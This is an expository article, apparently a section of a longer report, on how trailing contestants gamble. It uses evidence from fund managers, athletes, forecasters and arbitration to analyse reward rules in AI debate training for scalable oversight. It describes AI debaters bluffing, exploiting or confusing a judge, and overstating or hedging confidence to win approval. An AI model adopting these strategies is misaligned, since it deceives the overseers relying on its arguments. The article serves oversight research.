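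Overconfidence can hurt a contestant who is behind. Suppose Bob trails by one point, as in the first example, but overestimates himself by two. He thinks he is one point ahead, so he expects to win 84 per cent of the time if he plays safe and 67 per cent if he gambles with σ = 2. He plays safe and wins 16 per cent of the time, when he could have won 33 per cent by gambling. If he overestimated himself by only half a point, he would still believe he was behind and would gamble. Training could still teach him to gamble whatever he believes, because gambling wins twice as often.

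### Assumptions that a debate may break

A contestant in the Seel–Strack model can choose almost any spread of results, but a debater can only use claims it can think of and the judge might believe. A wider spread doesn't help if it never reaches the level needed to win. In the earlier example, the wild claim won half the time because it moved the judge from 30 per cent to either 5 or 55. A claim that moved the judge to either 15 or 45 would still be a gamble, but it would never win. If the debate is about a short proof that the judge can check line by line, the losing side may have no claim that could move the judge past 50 per cent. The predicted amount of risk also depends on what contestants can choose. Fang and colleagues note that models limited to symmetric luck typically predict either no risk or the maximum, whereas their own model always predicts an amount in between.

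Unlike the fair bets in the casino tournament, which leave the average stack unchanged, a false claim may change the average verdict. It may lower the average because a judge who catches the lie may also stop trusting the debater's other points. It can also raise the average, in which case the claim is judge exploitation rather than a gamble.

Debaters can also attack each other's claims, whereas casino players can't interfere with each other's bets. Suppose Alice can expose half of the bluffs that would otherwise have taken Bob to 55, and each exposed bluff leaves him at 5. He now wins 25 per cent of the time instead of 50, and his average verdict falls from 30 to 17.5. Bluffing is still worthwhile if a careful speech was certain to lose, but not if a careful speech would have won 30 per cent of the time. A reply good enough to deter bluffs in close debates may therefore fail to deter them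 in hopeless ones.

Finally, the Seel–Strack contest compares the players only at the end, and they don't learn each other's position before then. In a debate with several rounds, a debater may see how it is doing and adjust. Seel and Strack describe a model by Anderson and Cabral (2007) in which two players watch each other continuously and earn rewards along the way according to the gap between them. Both take risks until one is far enough ahead, and then the leader switches to safe play. A debater who trails after the first of three speeches may also wait before taking a risk, since the opponent might still make a mistake. It can no longer wait in the closing speech, and if the opponent has no further reply, its position is much closer to Bob's in the first example.

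## How people behave when they fall behind in contests

The theory predicts that contestants who are behind will take more risk than those who are ahead, at least if the leader plays safe and the gap is small enough to close. Mutual funds provided an early test of this in people. Investors tend to move money into the funds that did best over the calendar year, and managers usually earn a percentage of the money they manage, so a manager who is behind in June has a lot to gain from very high returns later in the year. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, compared 334 growth-oriented funds between 1976 and 1991. Funds that were losing at mid-year tended to raise their volatility (the spread of their returns) by more than funds that were winning.

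This result relied on monthly returns, and half a year contains only six of them, which is very little data for estimating volatility. When Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, used daily returns instead, the difference between losing and winning funds disappeared. Busse traced the earlier finding to a bias in the monthly estimates, which arises because a fund's returns on successive days are correlated.

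Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the test with daily returns from 1999 to 2022 and 58,419 yearly fund records. They ranked each fund at the end of June against others with the same investment style, then compared its volatility in the two halves of the year. Compared with the middle three-fifths of funds, volatility fell by 0.42 percentage points more in the top fifth and 0.34 points more in the bottom fifth. So the leaders became slightly more cautious than the funds at the bottom, but the funds at the bottom did not gamble. These differences are small compared with the average fund's volatility of 20 per cent.

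Chen and colleagues had expected the leaders to reduce their risk. In their model, which has several rivals and no penalty for taking risk, everyone takes the maximum risk from the start. Contestants who fall behind therefore can't add more, and only a leader with a large enough lead has a reason to take less. The data fit this part of the model. For every extra percentage point of lead, the leading funds cut their volatility by a further 0.63 points, and they cut it more when the researchers measured the change late in the year.

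The model does not explain why trailing funds also cut their risk. Chen and colleagues suggest that managers with poor results may fear losing their jobs. Another possibility is that funds that happen to take unusual risks in the spring are more likely to end June near the top or the bottom. If their risk then returns to normal, both groups will seem more cautious. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the size of the gap mattered much more for leaders than for trailing funds.

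A debater rewarded only for winning has no job to lose and is penalized no more for a crushing defeat than for a narrow one, so the caution of trailing fund managers is a poor guide to debate training. The caution of leading managers is more relevant because it requires only a lead worth protecting. The fund studies also show why comparing winning and losing debaters is not enough. If losing debaters make more bold claims than winning ones, the losers may be gambling or the winners may have become careful. A researcher would need evenly matched debates as a third group to tell which.

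### Weightlifters and biathletes

Researchers can see how much risk a weightlifter means to take, because lifters announce the weight before each attempt. In most other contests, researchers have to infer the intended risk from how much the results vary. Lifters get three attempts at each of two types of lift, and their best successful lift of each type counts toward their total. A heavier weight adds more to the total but is more likely to end in failure. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. To keep differences in ability from distorting the results, they compared the same athlete's choices at different ranks within a single competition.

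Athletes announced about 1.8 kg more when they were in sixth place than when they were in first, which is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. The effect shrank further back and disappeared somewhere between eleventh and fifteenth place. A simpler estimate halves the effect but also puts the peak at sixth place. In that estimate, the largest steps between neighbouring ranks are from first to second and from third to fourth, the cutoff for a medal. Athletes also added about 1.2 kg when the rival just ahead was close and the one just behind was far away, and subtracted about as much when the reverse was true.

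The pattern supports the premise that contestants who are behind take more risk, but only for those who could still catch up. A lifter in fifteenth place will rarely win a medal by adding a few kilograms. A debater who is far behind may still have reason to take risks, because an invented error in a proof could overturn almost any position if the judge believes it.

The leaders chose lighter weights but were less likely to lift them. At any given weight, an athlete in sixth place was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than the same athlete in first place. Each extra kilogram lowered the chance of success by only about one point, so choosing heavier weights in sixth place offset little of this advantage. Genakos and Pagliero put the leaders' failures down to pressure. Athletes also did worse at the Olympics and World Championships than at the less prestigious European Championships,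 and tiredness from earlier lifts explained very little. A trained model has no obvious counterpart to this kind of nervousness.

In biathlon, athletes alternate between cross-country skiing and rifle shooting, and in most races each missed shot adds a penalty of extra distance or time. Skiing hard just before the shooting range gains a few seconds but makes it harder to aim. *Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022) examined 130 World Cup races in which all the athletes were on the course together, and measured their speed on the last stretch before the final round of shooting. Athletes who skied that stretch one standard deviation faster (about three seconds in one of the races) missed about 6 per cent more shots.

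Athletes skied this stretch about 0.2 standard deviations faster with one rival within five seconds ahead than with none. A rival just as close behind had only about a quarter of this effect. The extra risk was tiny, since the two estimates together imply about 1 per cent more misses. Athletes might also have gone faster because they were following someone. Gürtler and colleagues think this is unlikely, because rivals had a stronger effect on the fourth lap than on the third, while a slipstream should help equally on both.

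In their model, as among the weightlifters, contestants who are far behind take less risk than those who are close behind. Working faster can gain them only a limited amount, while mistakes can set them back much further. Bob's gamble in the earlier examples had no such limit on its gain, so it became more attractive the further he fell behind. A debater who can only speak with more confidence is like the skier, while one who can invent a decisive quotation is closer to Bob.

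### Risk that doesn't help a contestant win

Researchers can use laboratory contests to test whether people gamble because it helps them win. In a contest run by Nieken and Sliwka (2010), which Embrey and colleagues summarize, the contestant who started behind tended to choose the riskier option, as the theory predicts. But people also take risks in contests where doing so makes them more likely to lose.

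In *No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015), 192 Norwegian students played 15 rounds of a betting game. Each student started every round with 100 units and could bet any number of them in a lottery that paid out one time in five. Whoever had the most units at the end of the round won a cash prize. Because everyone started level and most bets lost, the best strategy was to bet nothing, but most students bet anyway. In a group of four, a student who bet less than everyone else would win whenever the other three all lost their bets, which would happen about 51 per cent of the time.

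| Contest | Average bet | Share of bets that were zero |
|---|---|---|
| Two players | 17.8 | 63% |
| Four players | 36.7 | 28% |
| Four players who see the winner's total after each round | 50.5 | 20% |

The students therefore took more risk when there were fewer winners, as in the models of prize-giving, even though the risk no longer served any purpose. Seeing the winner's total led them to take even more risk. The winner was often someone whose bet had paid off, and the higher the winning total in one round, the more the others bet in the next. In a two-sided contest like a debate, the students bet much less, and most of their bets were zero.

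Eriksen and Kvaløy suspect that people associate winning with risk because the success stories they remember tend to involve it. A language model could pick up the same association from human writing, but training should weaken it if bold claims lower the model's reward. The students learned to some extent in only 15 rounds. In the most competitive version, the share who bet nothing rose from under 10 per cent in the first rounds to just over 30 per cent in the last. A model gets far more practice than that in debate training.

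People may also gamble because they enjoy it. Embrey and colleagues had students play the Seel–Strack contest with unfavourable bets, then removed the rival, which made stopping immediately the best choice. The students kept gambling in much the same way. When the odds were worst, they were even less likely to stop immediately alone than in the contest. Without the test with no rival, the researchers could have attributed all of this gambling to competition. Consultancy provides the same check in research on debate.

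Pride seems to affect risk-taking as well. In an investment experiment by Dijk, Holmen and Kirchler (2014), students who could see that they were behind moved towards assets with a small chance of a large gain, while those who were ahead moved towards assets with a small chance of a large loss. They did so whether or not their pay depended on rank. In a later experiment by Kirchler and colleagues (2018), finance professionals took more risk when they were ranked, even when their pay didn't depend on it, while students did so only when rank affected their pay. Debate training cannot by itself teach a model to respond to rank alone, because a rank that doesn't change the reward gives the training algorithm nothing to reinforce.

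*Peer Information and Risk-taking under Competitive and Non-competitive Pay Schemes* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2016) is the laboratory study that comes closest to testing bold claims, because its participants took risks by answering with little evidence. In it, 400 students guessed whether most of 15 hidden cards were red or green. They could turn over between 5 and 15 cards before each guess, but only 100 in total, so they had to choose between making many guesses with little evidence and making fewer with more. Their score was the number of right guesses minus the number of wrong ones. Some students earned $1.50 per point. The others competed in groups of five, where the highest scorer earned $2.50 per point, the lowest $0.50 and the rest $1.50.

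Competition made the students more careful when they knew nothing about their rivals. They made about one fewer guess than students with fixed pay, from an average of about 13, although the statistical evidence for this difference is weak. When they could see their rivals' scores, strategies or both, competition instead led to about one more guess. Among students who saw only scores, those who competed made about half a guess more for every point by which they trailed the leader. But they also made more guesses the further they were above the lowest scorer, so being behind was not the only thing that encouraged risk.

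Hasty guessing was also the better strategy, because turning over only five cards gave the highest expected score under both pay schemes. It was therefore not quite gambling in the sense used here. A student who saw a rival far ahead may simply have concluded that being so careful was a mistake. Brookins and colleagues note that luck made it hard for the students to learn which strategy worked. The DeepMind procedure makes this much easier for a model to learn, because it compares the rewards of several replies to the same position.

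### Forecasters who exaggerate

In forecasting contests, people take risks through the claims they make. The organizers usually score each forecast with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get the highest average score by stating the probability they believe. The quadratic rule, for example, awards 1 − (*y* − *x*)², where *y* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. But when only the highest scorer wins a prize, forecasters aim to finish first rather than to maximize their average score.

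Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. Suppose Bob thinks an event is 80 per cent likely and expects Alice to say 90. If he says 80, he beats her only if the event doesn't happen, which he considers 20 per cent likely. If he says 95, he beats her whenever the event happens, so he expects to win 80 per cent of the time. Under the quadratic scoring rule, his expected score drops only from 0.84 to about 0.82. Witkowski and colleagues also summarize an analysis by Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), which found that two forecasters who care partly about their scores and partly about beating each other typically state more extreme probabilities than they believe.

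A forecaster who knows nothing has even more to gain from claiming certainty. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) analyse a contest over a single event in which one forecaster knows the true probability and the other has no information. Suppose Alice knows that a coin has a 90 per cent chance of landing heads, and Bob knows only that Alice is better informed. In equilibrium, Alice says that heads is certain. If Bob honestly says 50 per cent, he wins only if the coin lands tails, which has a 10 per cent chance. He does best by picking heads or tails at random and claiming to be certain, which gives him a 30 per cent chance of winning. Half the time he agrees with Alice, and the tie gives him an even chance. The rest of the time, he wins if she is wrong.

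Bob, the weaker contestant, is bluffing. His bluff doesn't depend on fear, pride or enjoyment of gambling, so a model trained to win such contests could learn to bluff too. But like the casino tournament, this contest allows no rebuttal, and Bob's confidence can't change how the coin lands, whereas it might sway a judge.

Monroe and colleagues show that a forecaster who is far ahead can gain from understating what it knows. Covering enough events therefore doesn't always make forecasters honest, though contest organizers often assume it does. Suppose Alice knows that each of ten events is 90 per cent likely, and Bob says 50 per cent for all of them. If Alice honestly says 90, she beats him when more than seven of the events happen. If she says 70, she beats him when more than six happen. Saying 70 lowers her average score but raises her chance of winning from 96 to 99 per cent, counting a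 tie as half a win.

This hedging resembles the leading funds' caution. It persists in longer contests, although the benefit can become negligible. With 32 such events, Alice would win more than 99.9 per cent of the time even if she were honest. A model that is clearly winning a debate might likewise make weaker claims than its evidence justifies. Stated confidence would be less useful to a judge if losing debaters overstated it or winning ones understated it.

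Uncertainty about the opponent can keep forecasters nearly honest. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) defines near-honesty strictly, requiring every report worth considering to lie within a small, fixed distance of the forecaster's belief on every event. Monroe and colleagues use a similar idea to show that two forecasters will stay close to their beliefs if both have a real chance of winning and neither can predict the other's report very well. The reason is similar to the one in Feng and Hobson's casino model. Bob exaggerated to 95 because he knew he had to get past Alice's 90. Without a clear target, exaggerating lowers his expected score and may not win him the contest.

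There is less evidence about what forecasters do than about what they should do. The best-documented case is Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data science platform Kaggle to predict the results of a US college basketball tournament. Landgraf modelled both the games and the forecasts that competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Monroe and colleagues add that winners of real contests have repeatedly reported more extreme probabilities to improve their chances. But winners are a misleading sample, because if many people exaggerate, a few will win by luck while the rest finish low and attract no attention.

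Landgraf had to work out what the other entrants would do, but a model in self-play can learn which claims win from its rewards alone. Debate training could therefore plausibly produce the habit seen in forecasting contests, even if few human forecasters have the time or skill to develop it.

Changing how the contest picks its winner can remove the incentive to exaggerate. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule without randomness can always make honesty strictly the best choice. Their solution is a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of the prize. With two forecasters and one event, Bob's chance is ½ plus half the difference between his score and Alice's. In the example where Alice says 90, Bob expects to win 50.5 per cent of the time if he honestly says 80, but only 49.4 per cent if he says 95.

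However, the worse forecaster wins almost as often as the better one. When there are many independent events, organizers can reduce this problem by holding a lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. This luck would matter less in debate training because it averages out over many debates.

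## How the scoring rule changes what a gamble is worth

The forecasting lottery reduces the incentive to exaggerate because a forecaster's chance of winning the prize rises steadily with the score instead of jumping when the forecaster takes the lead. Designers of debate training can make a similar change. Let *p* be the probability the judge assigns to Bob's side at the end of a debate. Bob's reward is a function of *p*, and its shape determines whether he gains or loses from a speech that makes *p* less predictable.

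### How arguments move a careful judge

A judge that updates correctly can't expect the next speech to raise or lower its belief on average. If it gives Bob 30 per cent but expects to be at 40 after he has spoken, it should already be at 40. His speech might take the judge up to 59 per cent or down to 1, but if the two are equally likely, the average stays at 30. From the judge's point of view, a speech can only spread its belief around that average.

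The average covers every debate in which the judge is at 30 per cent, so a good argument can still raise the judge's average in the debates where Bob is right. Bob usually knows more than the judge about whether he is right. Suppose he makes the same sort of speech in 1,000 such debates with a well-calibrated judge, so that he is right in 300 of them. The judge ends at 59 per cent in 500 debates, and Bob is right in 295 of those. The judge ends at 1 per cent in the other 500, and Bob is right in 5. The speech therefore takes the judge to 59 per cent about 98 per cent of the time when Bob is right. When he is wrong, it does so only 29 per cent of the time, and the judge's average falls to 18 per cent.

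If Bob knows he is wrong and his reward rises linearly with *p*, he therefore prefers a careful speech that leaves the judge at 30, but only if the judge doesn't treat caution as a sign of a weak case. If his reward depends only on whether he wins or loses, he still prefers the risky speech, because a 29 per cent chance of winning is better than none.

Judge exploitation is different, because a trick that always raises the judge's belief pays under every reward that increases with *p*.

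### One gamble under five rules

Suppose Bob doesn't know whether he is right. He can make a careful speech that leaves the judge's probability for his side at 0.30, or a wild claim that leaves it at 0.59 or 0.01 with equal chances. Alice has the remaining probability, which is 0.70 after the careful speech and either 0.41 or 0.99 after the wild claim. The table gives each side's average reward. Alice's figures also apply if she takes the gamble herself.

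| Reward | Bob, no gamble | Bob, gamble | Alice, no gamble | Alice, gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-or-lose: 1 if *p* is above ½, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Linear: *p* | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Squared: −(1 − *p*)² | −0.49 | −0.57 | −0.09 | −0.17 |
| Logarithmic: log₂ *p* | −1.74 | −3.70 | −0.51 | −0.65 |
| Log-odds: ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) | −0.85 | −2.12 | 0.85 | 2.12 |

The win-or-lose reward jumps at one half. Spreading the verdicts can only help Bob, who is below that point, and can only hurt Alice, who is above it. Under the linear reward, each point of probability is worth the same, so the spread makes no difference to either of them.

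The squared and logarithmic rewards are concave, so each further point of probability is worth less than the one before. Under the logarithmic reward, Bob gains 0.98 if the judge moves from 0.30 to 0.59 but loses 4.91 if it moves to 0.01. A convex reward, under which each further point is worth more, favours gambling. If Bob's reward were *p*², for example, the gamble would raise his average reward from 0.09 to 0.17.

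The rules also differ in how often the wild claim must succeed to be worth making. Under the win-or-lose reward, any chance of success is enough. The claim must succeed more than 50 per cent of the time under the linear reward, 60 per cent under the squared one, 76 per cent under log-odds and 83 per cent under the logarithm. Under these four rules, training would favour a bluff only if it exploited the judge well enough to exceed the threshold.

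Much of the logarithm's effect comes from probabilities near zero. If the gamble led to 0.50 or 0.10 instead, it would lower Bob's average score only from −1.74 to −2.16. A judge who never reports a probability near zero, however blatant the lie, therefore deters Bob much less. The logarithm also makes small gains valuable to a debater who is almost certain to lose. Moving the judge from 1 to 2 per cent raises the score as much as moving it from 50 to 100, so such a debater has a strong incentive to find any trick that raises the judge's probability even slightly.

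The log-odds reward encourages the debater who is ahead to gamble and discourages the one who is behind, which is the reverse of the usual pattern in Go. Alice gains as much from moving the judge from 99 to 99.9 per cent as from moving it from 50 to 91 per cent, so she has reason to overstate a case she has nearly won.

### Turning verdicts into rewards in practice

Experiments have used several of these rules. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) scored debaters by the share of debates they won, so a narrow win counted as much as a decisive one. Each debater argued both answers to every question, which removed the advantage of getting the easier side, but each debate still counted only as a win or a loss.

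In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman describes a reward that depends on the judge's confidence. If the judge is 75 per cent confident in one side, that side gets a small positive reward and the other a small negative one. The AI company Anthropic used the log-odds version in 2023, according to *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. Two copies of its model Claude 2 each wrote one argument about a story that the judge had not read. The judge, another version of Claude 2, assigned each answer a score called a logit. One side's reward was the difference between the two logits, which is the log-odds, and the other side's was the same number with the sign reversed.

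The debaters became more persuasive. Bowman reports a gain of about 100 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, enough to win about 64 per cent of debates against the untrained version. When the researchers also trained the judge on correct answers, its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent over 50 training steps. We can't tell from these results whether leading debaters became bolder, as the log-odds reward would encourage. Neither debater saw the other's argument, so a debater could judge whether it was leading only from the story and the answer it had to defend.

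Other experiments ask the judge for votes instead of a probability. Suppose each vote independently goes to Bob with probability *p*. His average share of the votes is *p*, so rewarding him for his share is the same as using the linear rule. Rewarding the side with the majority is again something like a step. With eight votes and a tie counting as half a win, Bob wins 13 per cent of the time if *p* stays at 0.30 and 35 per cent if he gambles on 0.59 or 0.01. More votes make the step sharper, since the majority then depends less on luck.

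A single vote is also linear on average if the judge votes for Bob with a probability equal to its belief. But if the judge votes the same way every time, as it might in the procedure that Kenton and colleagues used, the step returns even when votes are averaged. Researchers can check for this by comparing the probability a judge states for a side with how often it votes for that side, or they can use the stated probability directly.

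### A logarithmic reward with human debaters

Michael and colleagues used the logarithmic reward for the debaters in their short-story experiment. The judge's score was log₂ of the probability they assigned to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round they requested.

The researchers deliberately left out the length penalty for debaters. The penalty was meant to keep speeches useful, but it could have made the losing side stop trying. A debater who expected to lose regardless could have saved points by losing sooner, perhaps by making a worse argument. For example, if Bob expected to end at 10 per cent, cutting one round would save him 0.05 points, as much as he would gain by moving the judge from 10 per cent to 10.35.

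The debaters had to support their claims with evidence. Each speech could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of certified quotation, highlighted in yellow so the judge knew it was word for word. A debater could misdescribe the scene around a quotation but could not invent the highlighted words. On average, debates revealed 3.5 per cent of a story.

Judges chose the correct answer in 84 per cent of 154 human debates, compared with 74 per cent of 96 human consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0. Consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were correct in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were more accurate when it defended the wrong answer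 as a consultant than when it defended the right one.

The researchers examined every human session that ended with the wrong answer, only about 25 of each kind. One session could have several problems.

| Problem in sessions judged wrongly | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
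| Dishonest side played to the judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Judge stopped straight after changing sides | 8% | 4% |
| Honest side lied and was exposed | 8% | 4% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

The debates that stopped early are the most relevant to gambling. In a third of the wrong debates, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, so the opponent could not answer the claims that had just persuaded the judge. A debater could not count on this, because the judge decided when to stop. Michael and colleagues see that uncertainty as useful, since debaters should always argue as though an opponent may get another chance to refute them.

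Judges were also overconfident near the top of the scale. In human debates where they were at least 95 per cent confident, they were right only 88 per cent of the time. This weakens the case for a linear reward, because if a judge's confidence jumps to nearly 0 or 1 as soon as it has a preference, a linear reward works almost like a win-or-lose one.

The logarithmic reward did not stop debaters from making desperate claims. In one randomly selected debate, about who owned an asteroid, a character in the story stated one of the answers almost word for word. The judge gave the debater arguing for the other answer 15 per cent. That debater then insisted that the character was lying, without any quotation to support it, which the opponent called a "hail mary" (a desperate last attempt). The debater finished at 1 per cent. The fall from 15 to 1 lowered the debater's logarithmic reward by nearly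 four points, but would not have changed a win-or-lose reward. However, the debater may have had nothing better to say and might have ended near 1 per cent anyway.

In another debate, chosen because it was unusual, a debater with the correct answer lied, apparently by claiming that a second woman, not the heroine, had shot one of the characters. The debater first made this claim when the judge's confidence in their side was 35 per cent. Confidence rose to 75 per cent, partly because the same speech also put earlier quotations in context. As the opponent challenged the story, it fell to 33 and finally to 1, and the debater lost. The example shows that even someone with a good case may bluff when they appear to be behind.

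These cases can't show whether a different reward would have led to more or less bluffing, because every debater had the same one. In pilot sessions, the researchers tested length limits, the judge's penalty and the order of speeches, but they don't report testing another reward formula for the debaters. The formula may also have mattered less to people than it would to a model in training. According to Bowman, the participants competed for "cookies and praise", and Michael and colleagues ranked them on leaderboards by average score. Anyone who cared mainly about coming first had incentives similar to those in a forecasting contest.

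### Why both sides may want an undecided judge

Logarithmic rewards are not zero-sum. If the judge ends at 50–50, each debater gets −1, for a total of −2. The total falls to −3.47 at 90–10 and to −6.66 at 99–1, so the debaters' combined reward is highest when the debate leaves the judge undecided.

Each debater may also have its own reason to want the judge to stay undecided. Suppose neither yet knows whether the evidence will take the judge to 99 per cent for Alice or 99 per cent for Bob, and the two are equally likely. Each debater scores an average of −3.33 if the question is settled, compared with −1 if the judge stays undecided. Once Alice knows that the evidence favours her, she has reason to present it, but she gains only 0.99 points if the judge moves from 50 to 99 per cent. Bob loses 5.64, so he has a much stronger incentive to confuse the judge than she has to inform the judge.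 The squared reward has the same problem in a milder form.

The blog post *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* warns that other well-meant changes can also weaken a debater's motive to expose flaws. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Mentioning it would add 5 per cent to the debater's chance of winning but create a 10 per cent chance of confusing the judge. The debater should mention the flaw if confusion counts as a draw, but keep quiet if it makes both sides lose. The logarithmic reward instead tempts debaters to confuse the judge, since confusion can leave both sides better off.

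Researchers don't want to force judges to decide. In the approach Bowman describes, a judge should stay at 50–50 if neither side has made a complete case, even if one side argued much better. This protects the judge from being confidently wrong, but it works best when debaters get no extra reward for keeping the judge at 50–50.

One remedy is to subtract the opponent's reward from the debater's own, which makes any of these rules zero-sum. Theoretical work often assumes such payoffs from the start, as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) does. Subtracting one logarithmic reward from the other gives the log-odds, and with it the leader's incentive to gamble. Subtracting one squared reward from the other gives

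*p*² − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − 1,

which is linear, so neither side gains from spreading the verdicts.

The difference between these two results illustrates a general limit. If the game is zero-sum and the rule treats both sides alike, any reward one debater loses by gambling goes to the other. If gambling lowers the expected reward of a debater at 30 per cent, a gamble with the same spread must therefore raise that of a debater at 70 per cent. Only a linear reward avoids this at every position. A designer who wants to discourage gambling by both sides has to give up the zero-sum property, and debaters may then prefer to keep the judge undecided.

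Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, use a similar subtraction to measure how strongly a protocol favours the truth. They have a model argue for the true answer and then for the false one, and compare the scores it would earn. If the judge gives the model's answer a probability of 80 per cent when it is truthful and 60 per cent when it lies, the difference between the natural logarithms is 0.29. Their experiments used squared scores instead, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. With squared scores, the formula simplifies to twice the difference between the two probabilities.

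The experiments used 100 primary-school mathematics problems. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and stronger models, some with calculators, were the debaters and consultants. Halving the results gives the percentage-point advantage of telling the truth.

| Protocol | Advantage of the truthful side |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 68 to 71 points |
| Judge alone, with no arguments | 62 points |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 61 points |
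| Consultancy, four versions | 14 to 18 points |

In an experiment by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, debate gave the best incentive to tell the truth, though it was not far ahead of a judge who heard no arguments. The experiment compared protocols, not reward formulas, so it doesn't show which formula is best. The researchers also prompted the models to argue for each answer rather than training them on the scores. Nor can an average like theirs detect gambling. A liar who always leaves the judge 30 per cent confident in the false answer gets the same result as one who alternates between 59 and 1 per cent, although only the second ever wins. The researchers suggest also looking at a protocol's worst results, which would help separate these cases.

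### Why a proper scoring rule doesn't make debaters honest

The logarithm is a proper scoring rule when applied to a forecaster, but in Michael and colleagues' setup it gave only the judge a reason to be honest. Suppose a judge believes that Alice's answer is 70 per cent likely to be correct. Reporting 70 gives an expected score of −0.88, before any penalty for extra rounds. Reporting 90 gives −1.10, and 99 gives −2.00. Michael and colleagues prove that misreporting always lowers the judge's expected score, by an amount equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

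The debaters' formula is the same except that it uses the probability of the debater's assigned answer instead of the correct one. Neither the truth nor the debater's belief appears in it. If Bob is defending a false answer, he scores −0.15 when the judge ends at 90 per cent on that answer and −3.32 when the judge ends at 10 per cent, as he would if it were true. The squared reward has the same flaw, because it always treats the debater's side as the right one.

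A designer could ask debaters for their own confidence and score it against the correct answer. This requires known answers, which are unavailable for the questions debate is ultimately meant to help with. And even a proper score may not be enough if the debater also wants to persuade. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) analyses a model that reports how likely its preferred action is to succeed. It is scored on accuracy but also benefits if its supervisor approves the action. With the squared score, its total reward is

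−β(*r* − *p*)² + γ*q*(*r*),

where *p* is the true chance of success, *r* is the chance it reports, *q*(*r*) is the probability of approval, and β and γ are the weights on accuracy and approval.

If the probability of approval equals the reported chance of success, the best report is *p* + γ/(2β), up to a maximum of 1. With β = 1 and γ = 0.4, a model with a 30 per cent chance of success does best to report 50 per cent. Doubling β, the weight on accuracy, halves the exaggeration to 10 points. A debater whose confident tone sways the judge is in much the same position, and it would exaggerate whether it was ahead or behind.

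### What arbitration suggests about extreme claims

Wage arbitration has long involved a similar choice of rules. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can award any amount, while in final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator must choose one side's last offer. Critics of the conventional form worried that arbitrators would split the difference and so encourage both sides to make extreme demands.

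Suppose a fair pay rise is 4 per cent. If the union asks for 6 and the employer offers 2, an arbitrator who splits the difference awards 4. If the union asks for 10 instead, it gets 6. This is judge exploitation rather than gambling, because the union gets more every time it exaggerates. Under the final-offer rule, an arbitrator who considers 4 per cent fair would reject the demand for 10 and choose the employer's 2.

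A rule that forces the arbitrator to pick a winner can thus restrain extreme demands, whereas a win-or-lose reward encourages a trailing debater to gamble. This is because a union can improve its chance of winning by asking for less, while a debater with an assigned side cannot change what it has to prove. Debaters who choose their own answers are closer to the union, because they can move to an answer that is easier to defend. They have even more reason to moderate than the union does, because a win is worth the same to them whatever answer they chose, while the union gets less when a smaller demand wins.

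Final-offer arbitration still leaves room for risk. Suppose the arbitrator's idea of a fair pay rise is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 6 per cent, and neither side knows what it is. In equilibrium, the union asks for 6 and the employer offers 2. Each wins half the time, and the average rise is 4. If the union asked for 5 instead, it would win more often, but the average would fall to 3.9. Asking for 8 would win only a quarter of the time and lower the average to 3.5.

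Real arbitrators are harder to exploit than the split-the-difference argument assumes. *Arbitrator Decision Making* found that awards depended on both the offers and the facts, and that arbitrators gave the offers less weight when the offers were far apart. A judge who discounted extreme claims like this would reduce the reward for making them. Fluet and Gabuthy (2014), in *Conventional versus Final-Offer Arbitration*, model an arbitrator who fully corrects for exaggeration. In their model, the parties spend less on misrepresenting their case under the final-offer rule than under the conventional rule, but the arbitrator's decisions are less accurate. Fluet and Gabuthy conclude that the conventional rule is better when accuracy is very valuable, as it is when a judge's verdicts train a model.

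Laboratory results don't clearly show whether conventional or final-offer arbitration leads to fewer disputes. Kritikos, in *The impact of compulsory arbitration on bargaining behavior*, found that a third of negotiations ended in dispute under conventional arbitration, compared with about a tenth when there was no arbitration. Final-offer arbitration increased disputes only slightly, and equal splits doubled to 80 per cent. But *A comparison of conventional, final offer, and combined arbitration for dispute resolution* found that disputes were least likely under conventional arbitration. Both experiments measured whether people reached agreement before arbitration, a stage that debates don't have.

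The same comparison tested a compromise that Brams and Merrill had proposed in *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration* (1986). If the arbitrator's preferred settlement lies between the two offers, the closer offer wins; otherwise, the arbitrator imposes the preferred settlement. Under this rule, a union that asks for 4 per cent gets 5 if the arbitrator thinks 5 is fair, so it doesn't need to ask for more in case the arbitrator is generous. In theory, this draws the two offers together, but in the laboratory it produced the most disputes of the three rules.

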